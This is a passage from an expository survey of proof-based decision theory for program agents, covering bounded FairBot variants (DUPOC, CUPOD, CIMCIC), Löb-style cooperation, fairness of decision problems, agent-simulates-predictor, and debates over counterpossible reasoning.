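Both methods can miss a lower bound that S proves. If action 1 yields 10 or 6 depending on R, they take action 2 and get 5, even though S proves that action 1 yields at least 6. A search for lower bounds, like the one for real-valued utilities, would find it. The reader proposed implementing the suggestion by adding A() = 1 → U() = 0 to S as a temporary axiom, which would cause another problem. S proves that action 1 yields 10 or 6, so with the new axiom it would also prove that A() ≠ 1, making every utility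 provable for action 1.

Slepnev was reluctant to call such an agent optimal because that might suggest he had solved games with unequal payoffs, where these worlds often arise. An agent that fails at least makes it clear that the problem is unsolved. His later agent does have a default, but he limits his claims about it to "fair" problems, in which every action provably implies at least one outcome.

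Ranked search returns its default only if S proves no utility for any action. Suppose action 1 has utility 10 if R is true, action 2 has utility 10 if R is false, and each has utility 0 otherwise. If S proves no utility for either action, the default determines whether the agent gets 10 or 0, and there is no basis in S for choosing one default over the other.

### Defaults when the proof bound is too small

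A program with a proof bound may take its default action even when the required proof exists in S. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* studies a version of FairBot that has a proof bound of k symbols and defects by default.

The proof FairBot needs against a program that always cooperates is short, but FairBot still defects if k is smaller than the proof's length. When FairBot plays against its own copy, a small k makes both programs defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated. With a large enough k and otherwise the same code, both cooperate.

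*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two programs with opposite defaults. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is another name for the bounded FairBot. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. With a bound of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program whose only instruction is to defect, because 10 characters are too few to write the proof. With a bound of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

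CUPOD looks like the more cooperative design, since it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. Against copies of themselves, however, both programs abandon their defaults once the bound is large enough:

| Program | Default | Against a copy, small bound | Against a copy, large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | defect | both defect | both cooperate |
| CUPOD | cooperate | both cooperate | both defect |

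Critch and colleagues put the DUPOC question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95 percent wrongly guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect. The usual argument was that each program waits for a proof about the other, which waits for a proof about the first, and so on forever.

The bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that DUPOC cooperates with its copy when its bound k is large enough. Let p(k) be the sentence "DUPOC with bound k cooperates with its copy". From the code, S proves that for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. The theorem then gives a threshold above which S proves p(k) for every k. The limit on proof length can be smaller than k, and if the work of verifying a proof grows in proportion to its length, any limit that grows faster than log k is enough. Proofs have to grow at least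 as fast as log k because writing k takes about that many symbols. For CUPOD, the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates" shows that both copies defect.

Critch and colleagues also describe a bounded program, CIMCIC, that corresponds to Fallenstein's formula a ↔ □(a → u), where a means that the program cooperates and u means that its opponent does. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects. If there is a short proof that two copies of CIMCIC both cooperate with each other, a few more lines turn it into a proof of this implication, so both cooperate. By the bounded Löb theorem, the two copies therefore cooperate once the proof-length limit k is large enough.

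### What other programs can prove about the default

A default also affects other programs that reason about the agent. Suppose a programmer changes FairBot's default from defecting to cooperating. The program now cooperates whether or not its search succeeds, and S can prove this in a few lines that don't depend on the search's result. An ordinary FairBot will therefore cooperate with it, but a program that always defects can exploit it.

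When a program's default differs from the action that a proof would trigger, it is harder to prove that the program takes its default, which requires proving that its search fails. With a provability oracle, S can't prove this, because proving that a search fails would also prove that S is consistent. For example, FairBot defects against a program that always defects, but PA cannot prove this. PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against unconditional defectors, so it looks for a proof of that defection in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

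The same limitation determines what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD, if both use an oracle for S instead of a bounded search:

1. If S were inconsistent, both searches would succeed. DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect.
2. A proof that CUPOD cooperates would therefore prove that S is consistent. S has no such proof, so DUPOC defects.
3. A proof that DUPOC defects would also prove that S is consistent. S has no such proof, so CUPOD cooperates.

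Each program takes its default, and DUPOC gets 3 while CUPOD gets 0. CUPOD loses because S cannot prove that DUPOC takes its default.

Critch and colleagues conjectured the same result for the bounded programs but left it open. An argument from symmetry doesn't quite work, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the two programs leaves those words unchanged inside the proof checker. The appeal to consistency isn't enough either, because S can prove that a bounded search fails by checking every candidate proof. A proof of the conjecture would have to show that DUPOC's search ends without finding a proof and that CUPOD cannot prove this within its own bound.

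## What it means for the chosen action to be best

The arguments for the 2010 agent and the halting-oracle agent show that each gets the utility it has proved for its action. Showing that the action is best requires two more conditions. S must prove what the best action yields, which it doesn't do in every world, and the outcome must depend only on the action, not on the code that produced it. One can also ask whether the agent has the right utilities for the actions it rejects.

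### Worlds that punish a program

Suppose TEXT is the source code of the proof-search agent, and the world program begins by reading the player's code:

```
def U():
    if source_of_player == TEXT:
        return 0
    return 1000 if A() == 1 else 500
```

In some worlds, the proof-search agent gets 0 whatever it does, while the one-line program `return 1` gets 1,000. Someone could write a world like this against any program, including `return 1`. Slepnev conceded in the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that in such worlds "all bets are off". A reader compared the agent to someone who writes a number on a sheet of paper. The outcome might depend on how the writer arrived at the number, on the handwriting, or only on the number. Slepnev's claims cover only worlds where the outcome depends on the number alone.

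A problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the action the agent returns, so that any two programs returning the same action would get the same utility in the agent's place. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor is accurate about every player. In a fair problem, no program can get more utility than the best action yields, and the 2010 agent gets that much if its search finds the intended proof for that action.

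Fallenstein had hoped for a standard of this kind that does not depend on the algorithm making the choice. In the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, every route has a length regardless of how it was found, so one can measure how much longer an approximate method's route is than the shortest one. In Slepnev's work, an action's outcome seemed to depend on the program doing the search. Slepnev replied that the agent cannot see the boundary between U() and A(), but the people studying it can, and they can compare what U() returns for different agents.

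This comparison needs more information than one world program contains. If P() is a fixed, rewritten copy of the agent, replacing the agent with `return 1` does not change the prediction. Whoever poses the problem must also specify how the predictor would respond to each player.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals on fair problems. In this theory, an agent considers what would follow if its decision function had a certain output. Reviewing the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that any neutral definition of fairness exists. A causal decision theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the player can't influence.

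Comparing programs avoids this dispute because it considers only what each program receives. It tells an engineer which program to build. Schwarz accepts that the engineer's question is meaningful but denies that answering it settles what is rational for someone already facing the boxes. In 2022 a commenter suggested treating thought experiments like unit tests, with each problem taking a strategy and returning a score. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as passing.

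Schwarz also gives a case where he thinks the new theory does worse. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used the same theory. Since he prefers a miserable life to none, the theory tells him to have the child, while a causal reasoner declines and lives well. A commenter objected that the problem fails the test for fairness because the same choice leads to different results for the two men. Declining gives the causal reasoner a good life, but it means that the man who uses the new theory was never born.

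### The figure for a rejected action

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may stop its search early and take both boxes because it has proved A() = 1 → U() = 5. Fallenstein pointed out that nothing guarantees that taking one box would have yielded 5, and added that the claim that it would have has "no clear meaning" except that the search found the theorem.

In a fair problem, one can define "best" from outside the algorithm by looking at what other programs get. A different program that takes one box in the same situation gets 1,000,000, so 5 is the wrong payoff for taking one box. But that program's result doesn't explain what it would mean for this program, with its own code, to return 1.

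The agent can choose well without a correct value for the action it rejects. If it takes one box because it has proved that doing so yields 1,000,000, it doesn't matter whether it valued taking both boxes at 1,000 or 7. Assigning too low a value to an action does harm only if that action is the best one.

### True beliefs that mislead the agent

Fallenstein's example of an intuition module that misleads the agent shows why one can't judge the figures by whether they are true. In its world, which pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, compare a good module with the misleading one. Each is 99 percent sure of one utility per action:

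| Utility expected from action 1 | Utility expected from action 2 | Action taken | Utility obtained | Confident beliefs that turn out false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | none |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | none |

In the second row, the statements to which the module assigns high confidence are true because the agent follows the module's bad recommendation. Rewarding confidence in true statements would not distinguish the two modules, since each assigns high confidence to exactly two true implications.

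Slepnev concluded that such a module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", because making true statements is not the same as making provable ones. He suggested that this distinction might be "the heart of decision theory". An agent that relies on proofs must prove a sentence before acting on it, so it can't use one merely because its action will make it true. In this world, S proves that action 1 yields 1,000, and the 2010 agent cannot also prove that action 1 yields 1 if its bound is large enough to combine the two proofs.

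The five-and-ten problem shows, however, that provability alone is not enough. The distinction between truth and provability helps only if the agent's search or its chicken rule keeps it from refuting an action too early. Slepnev doubted that Dai's intuition subroutine could offer the same protection, because any proof that it worked would need too many assumptions about its good behavior that human mathematical intuition does not satisfy.

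### Games with unequal payoffs

Consider two players who can each pay 1 to benefit the other. Player 2 receives 10 if player 1 pays, and player 1 receives 9 if player 2 pays. If both pay, player 1 nets 8 and player 2 nets 9. If neither pays, both get 0. The players maximize different utilities, so neither is a renamed copy of the other, and they can't rely on the lemma that copies make the same move.

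To prove that paying yields 8, player 1 would have to prove that player 2's search doesn't find a higher utility for refusing, which brings back the problem of S's consistency. The obstacle is less clear when the searches are bounded. For any fixed n, S can prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* lists as an open question whether S can do so in about n symbols.

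Solving this problem would still not settle which outcome the players should reach. Slepnev illustrated this with a game in which two programs read each other's code and each names a whole number. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount it named. Otherwise both get nothing. An algorithm that treats identical players alike names 5 against a copy of itself. If it also maximizes its utility against fixed opponents, it names 1 against the program `return 9`. Its opponent would therefore do better to submit `return 9` than a copy of the algorithm. By contrast, when programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by recognizing each other's code, neither player has a reason to switch to a different program.

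Fallenstein was not sure that naming 1 was a mistake. Suppose the agent finds a rock with "9" written on it in place of the other player. If someone left the rock there because they expected the agent to give in and name 1, the agent's policy affects whether the rock is there, and a policy of giving in may not be best. If the rock is there for some unrelated reason, the agent gains nothing by refusing. Fallenstein could not formalize this argument.

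Fallenstein proposed an algorithm that plays the strategy with the best worst case unless it can prove that another is better. This seemed to handle some standard symmetric games, but it did not extend well to games in which the players have different options. If one player does X unless it can prove that Y is better, and the other does A unless it can prove that B is better, Fallenstein saw no way to prove that they could reach X and B, even when that was the best outcome for both.

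Slepnev thought people were confusing fairness between players with enforcement. Programs that can read each other's code can enforce an agreement, but that ability doesn't determine which agreement they should make. A reader referred him to a 1953 paper by John Nash that gives a unique solution for two-person games, but Slepnev could not turn it into a form of utility maximization. The question doesn't arise for FairBot because its programmer has already chosen mutual cooperation as the goal. Work on such programs has advanced further. According to Levine, researchers have formalized proof-based games in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and can automatically generate proofs that two given programs cooperate.

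### A powerful agent and a weak predictor

More computing power can leave an agent worse off. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a commenter recalls a version of the number game in which a human plays against an updateless agent that can fully simulate them. The human expects the agent to foresee whatever they write, so they write 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1.

Gary Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" problem, which Slepnev posted in May 2011, has the same structure. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* turns a model of Slepnev's into a proof. The agent uses ranked search with an oracle for PA. The predictor P() searches only proofs of limited length, but it works in ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. P() fills the second box only if it proves that the agent takes one box.

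1. Suppose P() predicts one box. PA can trace the predictor's finite run, so it proves this prediction, and therefore that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000. The agent asks about this utility first and takes both boxes.
2. Suppose P() predicts two boxes. PA proves this too, so the second box is provably empty. The best utility that PA proves for any action is 1,000, for taking both boxes, so the agent takes both.
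3. ZFC proves in a few lines that one of these cases holds and that the agent takes both boxes in each. If the predictor's limit is long enough, it finds this proof and leaves the second box empty.

The agent gets 1,000. It gets 1,000,000 if the two programs swap proof systems and search limits, so that the agent searches ZFC up to a limit and the predictor searches all of PA. It is provable in ZFC that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box yields 1,000,000, but it can't prove the prediction without assuming something about its own action. It takes one box, and a trace of its run gives a proof of this in PA.

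*Agent Simulates Predictor using second level oracles*, based on an idea by Jessica Taylor, obtains both results without limits on proof length. One program has stronger axioms and the other has a stronger oracle. So the failure is not caused only by a badly chosen limit.

A commenter on the first of these posts suggested that taking both boxes might be right, because PA does not prove that the predictor's system is consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that taking one box yields 0 but does not prove that it yields 1,000,000. With spurious proofs, one would expect PA to prove both.

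Another suggestion was that the predictor look only for a proof of one-boxing, as FairBot looks only for a proof of cooperation. A reply in *If proofs of one-boxing and two-boxing are both valid* was that the agent would still take both boxes unless it also limited itself to one kind of proof. Nesov's tentative repair also changes both programs, adding a guard that keeps the agent from deriving the prediction too early. He suggested that controlling an event might mean making it unpredictable in itself but predictable given one's own action.

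One could excuse the agent by calling the problem unfair, because two programs that take the same action can get different amounts. In 2011 Slepnev thought the problem fair in a sense, since a simple program that always takes one box gets the million. But the weak predictor may fail to predict that a complicated program will also take one box, and so leave the second box empty.

In 2018 Slepnev described three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems: single-player games with a sequence of moves, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. "Agent simulates predictor" fits none of them, and he had found no suitable class for ordinary programs. Another commenter imagined a long series of these problems, with a predictor that learns from earlier rounds. The predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy regardless of the agent's source code, so only the policy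 would matter.

### Graphs and proofs

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) compares proof search with a graph-based approach. A counterpossible is a conditional with an impossible premise, such as "if this program returned 2" about a program that returns 1. The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma against an identical agent, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

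In a causal graph, each player's action has its own node. To evaluate an action, one cuts the arrows from its causes, sets the node to that action, and works out the effects. This leaves the other player's action unchanged, so defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating. A logical graph adds a node for the shared algorithm, with arrows to both actions. Setting that node changes both actions, so cooperating yields more.

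Nobody knows how to build such graphs in general. The builder must recognize the same algorithm in different or scrambled code, and must also handle imperfect copies. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating then yields 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The graph needs a separate node for the chance event to produce this result. The builder would also need a rule for how a change in one algorithm affects others that only resemble it or try to predict it.

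Proof search needs no graph, because a proof about the world program already covers every place the agent occurs. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a great advantage, but they list several drawbacks. The method needs an oracle, it fails when PA cannot prove a definite outcome, and it can give wrong conclusions about programs other than itself. They also see a problem with handling chance, because an agent that used expected utilities conditional on A() = a would need the probability of an outcome given an event of probability zero.

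The last problem can be avoided for some random events. The world program can average over the 80 and 20 percent cases, as it averages over the coin in counterfactual mugging, and S then proves values of 1.6 and 1.4. But averaging does not help when the agent is uncertain what follows from its own code. Soares and Fallenstein leave open whether logical implication is the right way to reason about actions, and whether any satisfactory general method exists.

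### Whether the suppositions make sense

Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* examines the orthodox theory that all counterpossibles are true. On this theory, if whales are mammals by nature, it is true both that they would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave the same. Such conditionals give an agent no more guidance than material implications with false premises.

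*Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) uses examples from the theory of computation to argue that some conditionals with impossible antecedents are false. If a program could decide which formulas of logic are valid, a program could also solve the halting problem. But Jenny argues that it is false that a program could then decide all truths of arithmetic. Mathematicians can check such claims by asking what a machine could compute with an oracle for validity. There is no equally standard check for claims that begin "if A() returned 2".

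Schwarz writes that "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions". In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption. If we suppose in the same way that a decision function recommends two boxes, it follows that the second box is empty, that it contains a million and that it contains a round square. Probabilities do not help, because someone who remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something those axioms refute no longer has a coherent probability function.

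Schwarz adds in passing that the difference between mathematical truth and provability won't help. This is right for an ordinary program and a reasoner with no limits, because the program's actual output is provable. The agents in this literature depend on exceptions to this. The 2010 agent stops before it can refute the actions it rejects, and the chicken rule keeps a sound S from refuting them at all. With that rule, someone certain only of what S proves can coherently give A() = 2 a positive probability. The supposition that A() = 2 is still false, and a stronger system may refute it, so what follows from it is relative to S.

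Schwarz also suggests that a player could avoid the impossible premise by supposing "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is possible because such agents exist. This resembles putting another program in the agent's place, and likewise requires knowing how the world would treat the other agents.

In 2023 a LessWrong user rediscovered the chicken rule for an agent without an oracle. For each action, the agent searches longer and longer proofs until it finds one that the action yields some utility. If it finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes it immediately. So if PA is consistent, any proof that the agent won't take an action must be longer than the shortest proof of that action's utility. In the user's view, the agent considers what follows if the world it already inhabits is one in which it takes the action, rather than imagining a different world in which it acts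 otherwise.

Critics reject this use of implication. A comment in *$1000 USD prize Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals* blames the five-and-ten problem on trying to use the logical "if" as the counterfactual "if". *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* objects that we should not infer an action's utility from having chosen it. The intended proofs in Newcomb's problem satisfy this requirement, but there are counterexamples to the criteria proposed for identifying such proofs in general.
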